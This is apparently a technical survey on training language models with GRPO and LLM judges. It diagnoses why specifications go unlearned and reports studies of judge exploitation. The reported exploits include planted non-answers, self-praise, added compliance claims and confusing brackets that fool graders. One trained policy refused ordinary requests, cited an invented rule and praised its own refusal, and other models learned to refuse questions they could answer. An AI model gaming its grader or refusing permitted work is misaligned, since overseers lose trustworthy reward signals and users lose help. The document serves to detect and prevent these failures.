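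Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the starting model produces a trigger and whether the responses that contain it tend to be right. Triggers associated with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common and tended to die out if they were rare. Triggers associated with right answers usually spread, even if they were rare, and made accuracy level off.

The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the models' final accuracy. In one test, the checker passed wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues limited this range to one side, the initial false-pass rate fell, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the errors now all pushed in the same direction.

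Using the exact checker for one training step in ten was enough to prevent most of the levelling off, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. A developer who can use a strong judge only occasionally might therefore limit the damage without removing the unwanted behaviour.

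Not every natural error grows in training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) found that the false passes ordinary test suites give to faulty programs raised the training reward by about eight points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged, and did not become more common over 800 steps. A likely reason is that each weak test suite misses a different bug, so the policy has no single habit that works across problems, as it would with a judge that overlooks compliments.

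### Predicting which loophole a policy finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether a developer could predict which of a real judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit. They studied 14 known kinds of non-answer that some judges mistake for correct solutions, such as meaningless symbols, bare claims of correctness and text addressed to the grader. For each kind they calculated its exposure:

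exposure = share of the policy's responses of this kind × judge's false-pass rate for it × responses per step

The exposure of a kind of bad reply is the number of undeserved passes it earns in one training step at the start of the run. In the running example, suppose that 3% of replies correct the user but add praise, and that the judge passes 60% of them. In a step with 256 replies, their exposure is 4.6. Good replies, which make up 2% of the total and pass 90% of the time, also earn 4.6 passes.

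The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced the 14 kinds of non-answer by itself. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, after replacing some with non-answers. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting models. This let them vary how often a kind appeared without changing how often the judge passed it.

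They then ran GRPO 36 times on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using seven judges and groups of eight for 300 steps. The judge provided the only reward, while a separate checker recorded which answers were correct. They counted a kind as exploited once its false-pass rate was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a weakness, the kind it exploited first had the highest exposure. The judge's false-pass rate alone identified the first exploit in six runs, and the policy's starting frequency alone did so in two. The policy also exploited kinds with higher exposure earlier. It exploited kinds only after they had collected between 234 and 804 undeserved passes, and in these runs it exploited no kind with an exposure below 1.92 passes per step.

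Lyu and colleagues recorded further predictions before ten more runs. Six of these runs started from models that had learned only two kinds of non-answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. One kind was more frequent, and the judge passed the other more often. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. In the other four, a fixed rule rejected one kind of non-answer, as a developer might do after discovering it. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these. Blocking the kind that the policy would have exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another.

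The single wrong prediction fits the formula for the average advantage. The judge passed 30% of responses of the predicted kind and 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the predicted kind had almost no advantage. A score that accounts for the overall pass rate separated exploited from unexploited kinds slightly better than exposure did.

The policy learned to exploit the judge in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and only on hard problems. The starting model had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts, and each easy problem in five to seven. The judge passed non-answers equally often on both sets, but a pass was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems because fewer of the other responses in the group passed. A specification that the policy meets only 2% of the time is even harder, so a false pass would usually be the only pass in its group.

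High accuracy on ordinary answers did little to protect a judge from being exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy on such answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model its developers had built it from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge passed certain non-answers far more often.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In some runs, the policy later switched to another kind of non-answer, which it still produced occasionally and which the judge passed even more often. The study's main limitation is that the researchers planted the non-answers. In three control runs without planted examples, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, and all the runs used one small policy. For a preference specification, the likely exploits would be replies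 that look ordinary but break one rule, and a policy may produce those often from the start.

### Judges that grade against written criteria

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploitation in tasks closer to preference training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and answer medical questions. One judge scored each response against written criteria. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever it detected an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

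They tested four features on each task, and the policy learned to exploit six of the eight combinations of feature and task. In the other two, the rewarded feature was probably too rare in the model's responses to be learned. For each of the six, the table shows the share of the benchmark's requirements that the trained model met, or of its points that the model earned. The model trained without any bonus scored 33.3% on instruction following and 47.4% on medical questions.

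| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A certain format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Phrases wishing the user well | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

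The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses early in training. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. On both tasks, the policy exploited a feature sooner when its odds ratio was higher. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good responses in which it appears. Self-praise took longest to spread but did the most damage, leaving both models worse than before training. Similarly, in the arithmetic results, triggers that went with wrong answers were the most harmful when they did spread.

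The bonus in these experiments was added to the quality score, so even an excellent response earned more by including the feature. A pass-or-fail judge gives no such bonus to a response that already passes. The incentive to include the feature is greatest while the policy still fails most of the time, as is normal when training on a rarely met specification.

Similar behaviour appears without planted biases. *AdvancedIF* reports that, in its instruction-following experiments with an all-or-nothing reward, the policy began to add statements that its response had followed every instruction, which misled the judge. The researchers report that they solved the problem by training a better judge and adding two criteria that told it to look for such statements. The fix worked because they had already noticed the behaviour and could describe it.

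Training with a better judge reduces wrong verdicts but does not fix a bad specification. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions and rechecked their responses with a panel of stronger models. The panel did not confirm most of the improvements seen under weak judges. Gupta and Joshi report that, among the medical criteria newly counted as met during training, the share counted wrongly grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge. There was no such growth with a strong judge. But judges that were not shown the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, so the criteria rewarded the wrong things.

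### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to fool if it reasons before giving its verdict. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of good judgement and trained smaller judges to match its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others first reasoned in the style of the large model. Each judge then provided the rewards for training other models with GRPO on general requests.

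All the policies trained with immediate judges learned to exploit them. Their scores from the training judge rose towards 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges appeared to succeed, since gpt-oss-120b also gave them high scores. But when Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 responses from one such policy, they found that every response refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule forbidding it, and then added a favourable assessment of the refusal. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to warn against this behaviour did not help. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, a different judge preferred this policy's responses to the baseline model's about 90% of the time.

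The policy had learned to exploit a weakness that the training judge shared with much stronger judges. A developer who checks a trained policy with a stronger judge could therefore get a confident but wrong confirmation. Reading a sample of this policy's responses would have revealed the problem immediately.

A judge's agreement with the large judge on a fixed set of responses did not predict the outcome of training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a reasoning judge with four billion parameters scored 85.9, and the policies trained with it received high scores from the large judge. An immediate judge with 14 billion parameters and a set of written criteria scored 89.7, but the policies trained with it ended up with low scores from the large judge. A fixed test set contains few of the unusual responses that a policy discovers during training.

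More capable judges may still reduce the damage. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that policies fooled more capable judges less often by the end of training. The gap in ability between policy and judge did not clearly predict when the policy began exploiting the judge, though 12 combinations are too few to rule out a connection.

### Good responses that the judge fails

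False fails withhold rewards for good behaviour instead of rewarding bad behaviour, so they might seem less dangerous. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, they mostly delayed learning. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add text that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

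The policy cannot always work around false fails. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Over 814 GRPO runs, they varied the judge and its strictness and tested the models on questions not used in training.

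Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 50%, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, which for that judge meant a threshold of 98%.

The stricter judge was especially likely to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included 12 about former capitals that the Llama model could already answer, and the judge rejected 11 of its correct answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" to 98% of questions about 187 other former capitals, which it had known before training but had not seen during it. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

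The model could still answer most of the questions that training had taught it to refuse. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

Changing only the 12 verdicts by hand confirmed that they were responsible. In a version with a more moderate threshold, the model refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. With the strict threshold, rejecting four of the 12 raised refusals from 31% to 85%. The trained model was even stricter than its judge, refusing most of the former capitals that the judge would have accepted.

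These models refused questions they could have answered about as often as models trained under equally strict but random rejections did, 25.5 per 100 against 26.6. Their refusals were concentrated in a few categories, which a developer watching only the averages would have missed.

Combining several judges did not help either, because they tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers, and the two models trained with it refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they could name before training.

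When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but the error hardly spread to new questions. However, a judge that favoured long answers led the model to give longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this. A preference specification is mostly about the form of a response, such as its length, so a judge's errors in applying one are likely to spread to new questions too.

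Yue and Vance avoided the lost category by replacing the judge with the model's own most common answer before training. This suits factual questions but would defeat the purpose of training on a rarely met specification, because the developer wants to change the model's usual response.

Their results may not carry over directly to a pass-or-fail specification. The models could always refuse for a reward of 0.5, which was more than a rejected answer earned, so the policy learned to refuse. Without such an option, a judge that fails every reply on some topic produces all-fail groups, from which the policy learns nothing. The researchers did not study open-ended writing, and in one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

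In the running example, a judge might accept blunt corrections about geography but fail them as tactless when the false belief concerns religion or illness. If it also passed gentle, evasive replies on those two topics, the policy could learn to be blunt about geography but evasive about religion and illness, and the average pass rate could still look good.

### How a strict judge makes an easy specification look hard

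Suppose that half of the policy's replies meet the specification, but a strict judge passes only 4% of those and none of the others. The observed pass rate is 2%, and only 15% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures. The log would look the same if the policy met the specification 2% of the time and the judge were perfect.

If the judge passes a random 4% of the replies that meet the specification and fails all others, training can still succeed, but slowly. Even a policy that always met the specification would have an observed pass rate of only 4%, so a developer might mistake a successful run for a failure and abandon it. Remedies for a rarely met specification, such as demonstrations or a copy of the specification in the prompt, would not fix this. They could make every reply meet the specification, and the judge would still fail 96% of them.

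A consistently strict judge can make the policy's replies curter than the developer intended. The judge from the earlier example counts every explanatory clause as a second reason, so it passes only the shortest corrections. The policy can learn to write those, and the observed pass rate can then climb towards 100%. These replies meet the specification, but the policy no longer writes the good replies that the judge wrongly failed.

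The most misleading case is a strict judge that also makes a few false passes. If it passes 4% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, perhaps because it marks blunt replies as unhelpful, then J is −0.01 and training slowly favours bad replies. As the policy loses the behaviour and the true pass rate falls from 50% to zero, the observed pass rate rises from 4.5% to 5%, which looks like a slight improvement in the log.

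Automatic checks are often too strict, even where correctness is well defined. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 mathematical responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Most of the errors came from differences in language, format or notation. In a related experiment, marking such answers correct raised the trained model's average score from 51.8% to 54.5%. A written preference leaves more room for interpretation than a mathematical answer, so a low observed pass rate is weak evidence that the specification is difficult for the policy.

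## How to find out why a specification was not learned

An observed pass rate that stays near zero has at least four possible causes. The policy may never produce a response that meets the specification, the judge may reject responses that do, failure on one requirement may keep responses that meet the others from passing, or a software fault may turn every reward into 0. The training log can look the same in all four cases. A few quick tests distinguish these causes, and a developer can run most of them before training starts.

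### Checking that the judge receives whole responses

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a first attempt at Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, in which a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response before it reached an answer. With the limit at 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of responses were incomplete and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. When a reward curve is flat, Verma checks whether responses finish, whether the scoring program finds the answer in them, and whether rewards differ within groups before suspecting the algorithm.

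If a judge's reply is malformed and the program records it as a 0, it looks like an ordinary fail in the log. The developer should count malformed verdicts separately and read about 20 complete exchanges, including exactly what the judge received. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who trained models with judges that emphasised or suppressed certain values, allowed up to three attempts at each verdict.

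Evaluation can break in the same way. In another of Verma's runs, the trained model seemed to have got worse because its reasoning reached the 512-token limit before it gave an answer, and the scoring program took a number from the reasoning instead. After Verma corrected the evaluation, the trained model scored 90.5% on 200 problems and the starting model 89.5%, so training had not damaged the model or clearly improved it.

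### Sampling the starting model

The next step is to sample the starting model on a few hundred training prompts, once with the prompts unchanged and once with the specification added. The temperature and length limit should match those of the planned run. Two samples of 300 responses each total about 1% of the 55,680 responses in the constitution run of Khursheed and colleagues.

If no response passes, a simple rule limits how high the observed pass rate (q) can be. The probability of seeing no passes in n responses is (1 − q)^n. This falls to 5% when q is about −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, the observed pass rate is therefore below

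3/n

Seeing no passes in 300 responses puts the pass rate below about 1%, and putting it below 0.1% takes 3,000 responses without a pass. These bounds assume independent samples, so the responses should come from many different prompts.

A pass rate below 1% doesn't mean that training will fail. At 1%, a step with 32 groups of eight would still have between two and three mixed groups on average, and Sun and colleagues' puzzle model spent about 450 steps below 1% before it succeeded. The rule also applies only to the judge's verdicts, so it gives no limit on the true pass rate if the judge rejects good responses.

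Comparing the two samples narrows down the cause:

- If few responses pass without the specification and many pass with it, the policy is probably able to comply and the judge able to recognise compliance. The obstacle is that the policy seldom behaves this way unprompted.
- If few responses pass in either sample, the model may be unable to comply, the specification may be impossible to meet honestly, or the judge may be rejecting good responses. More sampling can't separate these.
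- If many responses pass in both samples, the specification isn't hard for this model under this judge. The cause of a flat curve then lies in the training settings or the software.

All three readings depend on the passes being deserved, which only people can confirm.

### Having people label passes and fails

People should label a random sample of passes and a separate random sample of fails, without seeing the verdicts. Let a be the share of passes that people accept and b the share of fails that they accept. The true pass rate is then

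p = qa + (1 − q)b

In the earlier case, the judge passes only 4% of good replies and no bad ones, and the policy meets the specification half of the time, so the observed pass rate is 2%. A developer who labelled only the passes would find them all deserved and might conclude that the judge was excellent. But people would accept about 49% of the fails, so the formula gives a true rate of success of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.49, or 50%.

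The sample of fails needs to be fairly large because fails vastly outnumber passes. If people accept none of 100 sampled fails, the 3/n rule puts b below 3%. With an observed pass rate of 2%, the true pass rate could still be nearly 5%, which would mean the judge is rejecting about 60% of the good responses. If people accept none of 300 sampled fails, the judge could be rejecting at most about a third of the good responses.

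People also disagree with one another. To check the automatic audit in their study of factual questions, Yue and Vance had three annotators label each of 200 answers. Their agreement was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators reached a decision on 189 answers and matched the audit on 93.1% of those. If people often disagree about whether a response meets a preference specification, the developer should rewrite the specification before blaming the policy or the judge.

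Even when a judge agrees well with people, it may be unclear how strict it should be. The automatic grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to measure sycophancy matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 responses. But when the researchers had three language models grade the same 28,402 responses, one flagged 42.1% as inappropriate agreement and the others flagged 32.2% and 30.6%. The choice of judge alone could similarly change the observed pass rate on a preference by ten percentage points.

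### Testing the judge on known responses

If the model rarely meets a specification, there are few good responses to label, so the developer has to supply some. People can write them, or the model can write them with the specification in its prompt and people can check that they comply. The developer can then make bad responses by changing one thing at a time in the good ones. In the running example, the developer would make four bad versions of each good response: one that doesn't call the belief false, one that adds a second reason, one that adds a hedge and one that adds praise.

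Testing the judge on 50 good replies and their 200 altered versions takes only 250 verdicts. Suppose that the judge passes 45 of the good replies, 30 of the 50 replies with added praise, and one or two of the 50 replies with each of the other three alterations. Its overall accuracy is about 84%, but only the breakdown by alteration shows that it often overlooks praise. The policy is likely to learn to exploit this weakness if it already praises users often.

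The altered replies should use wording that the policy produces. Lyu and colleagues studied which non-answers a judge would accept in mathematics, and found that the false-pass rate of a particular string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for its kind. To calculate exposure, they also drew 4,000 responses from the starting policy and measured how often it wrote each kind of non-answer. That sample was about 5% of the number of responses in one of their training runs.

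The good replies should cover every kind of prompt that the policy will face. Yue and Vance recommend counting how often the judge rejects each kind of known-good answer before training, because their models stopped producing whole categories of answers that the judge mostly rejected. In the running example, the kinds might be false beliefs about geography, history, religion and illness.

The developer should also have the judge assess the same reply several times. If a bad reply passes only once in ten attempts, the error is mostly random and tends to average out in training, but the policy can learn to rely on an error that occurs every time. A judge that always picks its most likely output, as the training judge of Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, will nearly always give the same verdict on the same reply. For such a judge, the developer can instead change a few words that don't affect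 compliance and see whether the verdict changes. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so the developer still needs the labels.

### What to log during training

The most useful record is the observed pass rate for each specification, requirement and kind of prompt. *MDP-GRPO* reports the average share of requirements met separately from the share of responses that meet them all. In the running example, which uses invented rates, these figures are 41% and 2%. A widening gap between them suggests that the policy is learning the easy requirements but not a hard one.

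All-fail and all-pass groups need separate counts, but common software combines them. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training program, describes a metric called frac_reward_zero_std, which is the share of samples whose group had no variation in reward, whether the responses were all right or all wrong. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which covers GRPO for image models, defines a similar ratio and treats a value that stays above 0.5 as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen difficulty, two problems that need opposite remedies.

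The combined figure for all-pass and all-fail groups is still informative when the pass rate is very low, because the share of all-pass groups can't exceed the average verdict. At a pass rate of 2%, at most 2% of groups can be all passes. At intermediate pass rates, the figure is ambiguous. If 60% of groups of eight are uniform and the average verdict is 0.30, the all-fail share could be anywhere from 35% to 60%.

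*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) inspected the uniform groups in a run that used GRPO and a judge to make a tool-using model unlearn selected knowledge, and found that most had only negative rewards. The average reward rose only from −0.65 in the first ten steps to −0.43 in the last ten, but the main score after training improved from 68.6 to 47.5 (lower is better). A disappointing reward curve can therefore accompany a real change in behaviour, which is another reason to test the trained policy directly.

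Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it falls as the policy becomes more certain. When every response in a group fails, entropy helps to distinguish a policy that is still producing varied responses from one that repeats a single bad one. Verma describes collapsed runs in which entropy fell from about 0.4 to below 0.05 and the responses within a group became identical. Reading the responses in one group side by side confirms the collapse.

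High entropy is not always a good sign. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared rewards for models that answer questions by searching. Entropy fell when the reward gave credit for partly correct answers. When the reward gave credit only for exact matches, entropy stayed high and the updates were smallest, as one would expect if the strict reward seldom gave the policy anything to learn from.

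KL divergence from the starting model is also worth logging, though Hugging Face's program records it only when the KL penalty is on, and it is off by default. If the divergence stays near zero while the pass rate is flat, the policy has hardly changed. If the divergence grows, the policy is learning something, even if not the specification. Response length can suggest what it is learning. Replies that keep getting shorter may mean that the judge scores curt answers higher, while a sudden rise in unfinished responses suggests that the length limit is the problem.

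Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL divergence exceeds about 0.5, and reports that such signals appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. These thresholds come from one practitioner's runs with automatically checked rewards, and Verma presents them as starting points. KL divergence averaged about 0.50 in the unlearning run, and its researchers found no sustained exploitation of the judge. Changes from a run's own earlier values are probably more informative than any fixed limit.

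### The gradient norm as a warning

The gradient is the list of weight changes that would raise the objective fastest, and its norm measures how large those changes are overall. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that the norm rose when a policy began to exploit a judge. They used a variant of GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The judge was a model three times as large that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

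Without any safeguard, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient norm increased as this happened.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that a policy which exploits a judge often depends on narrow tricks, so a small change in the response causes a large drop in the score. These tricks create steep peaks in the reward, which produce large gradients, so the researchers penalised the gradient norm. The table shows accuracy on test questions after training with each reward.

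| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Automatic check, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |

The gradient penalty worked better than the KL penalty in both models, but neither worked as well as checking the answers automatically. The results for the larger model come from single runs.

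Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient norm could be a misleading diagnostic if a judge gives high scores to a broad region of wrong answers, because a policy could settle there with a small gradient. They didn't see this happen, but a judge that overlooks praise of any kind might create such a region.

The norm can also rise for harmless reasons. When a rarely met specification starts to be learned, more groups contain both passes and fails, so updates grow. In a summarisation experiment by the same researchers, the norm jumped at the start of each training phase, while the reward was improving quickly, and fell once the reward levelled off. A rise is a good reason to read the latest passing responses, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The developer should log the norm before clipping, since many programs cap it, which would hide the rise.

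### Testing the trained policy on new prompts

A fall in the pass rate on held-out prompts is an obvious warning. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) proposes that training and held-out rewards should level off together in a healthy run, and treats a lag in the held-out reward as a measure of reward hacking. But the lag could also come from memorisation of the training prompts. If the training judge also scores the held-out prompts, a trick that exploits the judge on every prompt will raise both rewards.

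A gap between training reward and evaluation score may come from a formatting mistake. Verma describes runs in which the reward rose while the score fell because training and evaluation used different templates to turn a conversation into text. Malformed responses were common in evaluation and absent from training, which pointed to the mismatch.

It is better to compare the training judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same responses to new prompts. A stronger judge can grade more responses than people can, but it may share the training judge's weaknesses, as it did with the policy that refused ordinary requests and invented a rule to justify refusing. So people should read at least some of the responses that both judges passed.

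The comparison should cover each kind of prompt separately. Fifty labelled responses per kind give a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a kind on which the policy has stopped complying. Unexpected results should be checked on a fresh sample. Yue and Vance suspected from only five test questions that their models had stopped answering questions about which country something is in, so they tested 2,569 new factual questions. Of the country questions that the untrained Llama model had reliably answered, models trained with strict judges refused 83%, models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and models trained with an answer key refused 3%.

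The developer should also sample the trained policy with the specification in its prompt. If it complies less often than the starting model did with the same prompt, training has damaged an ability the model already had. If it complies as often as the starting model did but still fails when the specification is left out, it has kept the ability but has not learned to use it without being told.

### Symptoms, likely causes and deciding tests

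| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate is near zero, and many responses are unfinished or many verdicts malformed | A software fault | Raise the length limit and read what the judge received and returned |
| Nearly all groups fail, and the responses vary | The policy seldom complies, or the judge rejects compliance | Sample with the specification in the prompt, and have people label fails |
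| Partial credit rises and then stops, but almost no response passes | One requirement blocks the rest | Measure each requirement's rate, then recalculate the pass rate without the rarest one |
| All-pass and all-fail groups both become more common | The policy has learned the easy prompts but never passes on the hard ones | Break the pass rate down by prompt |
| Passing responses have nothing obvious in common | Random verdicts | Repeat the verdicts on the same responses |
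| Entropy drops and responses in a group are nearly identical | The policy has settled on one reply | Read whole groups side by side |
| The policy changes suddenly and the gradient norm spikes | Too few passes, or noisy probability ratios | Make one update per batch, then separately raise the pass rate by adding the specification to the prompt |
| The pass rate rises, but people see no improvement | False passes | Have people label recent passes |
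| The pass rate rises in training and falls in evaluation | Exploitation of the judge, memorisation or different templates | Use one template for both, then have people label both sets |
| Results are good on average but poor on one topic | The judge rejects good responses on that topic | Count false fails by kind of prompt |

A specification can go unlearned for more than one reason at once. For example, if the policy never complies but the judge makes random errors, the judge's false passes can keep the logged pass rate above zero and hide the policy's failure to comply.

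### Three runs with the same flat curve

Suppose three developers each train a different model on the specification from the running example, with an all-or-nothing reward. In each run, the observed pass rate stays near 1% for 200 steps, and about 92% of the groups of eight responses contain only failures. KL divergence and entropy barely change. These figures are invented.

The first model writes long, friendly answers and almost never meets any of the four requirements. The second meets the whole specification in half of its replies, but its judge counts every explanatory clause as an extra reason and fails nearly all of those replies. The third often gives one reason without hedging or praise, but it calls the belief false in only 0.5% of its first sentences. Each judge passes about 1% of bad replies, and the second judge passes good replies no more often.

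| Test | The model never complies | The judge rejects compliance | One requirement blocks the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in 300 replies to ordinary prompts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Passes in 300 replies with the specification in the prompt | 217 | 3 | 8 |
| Good replies among 50 passes from the log | 0 | 25 | 2 |
| Good replies among 100 fails from the log | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Rates of the four requirements, as labelled by people | 1% to 5% each | 84% each | 0.5%, 60%, 40%, 45% |

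The developer can test for the first cause by adding the specification to the prompt. If the model then complies and the judge recognises that it has, the problem is that the model never behaves this way without the specification in its prompt. The developer can use the prompted model to generate demonstrations, then train the model on them before starting GRPO.

That test doesn't separate the other two runs, because the difference between three and eight passes in 300 could easily be chance. The labelled fails do separate them, because people accept half of the second model's failed replies and none of the third's. The second developer should correct the judge's prompt and test the judge again before training, since demonstrations would not help.

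In the third run, the rates for the four requirements show that the main obstacle is the requirement to call the belief false. Without it, the true pass rate would be 10.8% instead of 0.05%. Putting the specification in the prompt helps only a little, so this developer probably needs demonstrations from people or another model. Partial credit alone would mostly teach the other three requirements.

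### A fourth run, whose curve rises

A rising curve needs the same scrutiny. Suppose that none of a model's replies meets the specification, but 3% correct the user and then praise the question. The judge passes 60% of these flattering corrections and 1% of everything else. The observed pass rate starts at 2.8% and can climb to 60% as flattering corrections replace the other replies.

People who label 50 recent passes from this run find that every one breaks the specification. The usual measures still look healthy, because the share of groups with both passes and fails grows from 20% to 98%, and the gradient norm may rise because more groups now contribute. Labelling only fails would not reveal the problem, because people would agree with the judge on all of them. In the second run above, the fails exposed the problem, so a developer needs labels for both passes and fails. The test with altered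 replies would have revealed the judge's weakness before training.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a case of the same kind. GRPO started from a model that already exploited an imperfect checker in 56.2% of its responses. The checker's acceptance rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions, each of which used only 320 training responses. The starting model exploited the checker far more often than an ordinary model would, so the speed of the change may be unusual. But because the acceptance rate rose even on test prompts, measuring it on new prompts would not have exposed the problem.

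### Comparing specifications under identical settings

If the tests find nothing wrong with the policy, judge or specification, the training settings may be the cause. The developer can check this with a control run that keeps every setting the same but uses a specification that the starting model already meets about half of the time and that the judge grades accurately. If the model doesn't improve in the control run either, the problem is probably in the settings or the software.

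A larger set of such runs could also show which specifications are hard to learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came close to this design. For each of 20 values, they wrote instructions to emphasise it and instructions to suppress it. Adding a neutral judge brought the total to 41 conditions. Every run started from the same model and lasted 1,000 steps, with groups of eight and 128 responses per step. The judge was always gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 1 to 5.

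The effect on sycophancy varied between values. The difference in inappropriate agreement averaged 2.95 percentage points, but was 5.98 points for supportiveness, 4.66 for narrative integrity and 3.97 for social harmony.

These differences do not show which values the model learned most easily. The instructions for supportiveness told the judge to reward responses that "validate their views", so a model that followed them would agree more. A small difference for another value could mean that the model failed to learn that value, or that it learned it without becoming more sycophantic. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, and for some, the emphasised version reduced inappropriate agreement.

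The reward under each judge's own instructions would be a better measure of learning, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues report it only as one average for the emphasised conditions and one for the suppressed conditions. They also do not give each specification's starting score. The scores from 1 to 5 gave partial credit that a pass-or-fail judge would not. Each condition was run only once, so some of the variation between values could be chance.

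An early check can be misleading. In the study, the average difference in inappropriate agreement was 0.34 points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and it was still growing at the end. The researchers saved a checkpoint every ten steps, so scoring each one under its own instructions would show how quickly the model learned each specification.
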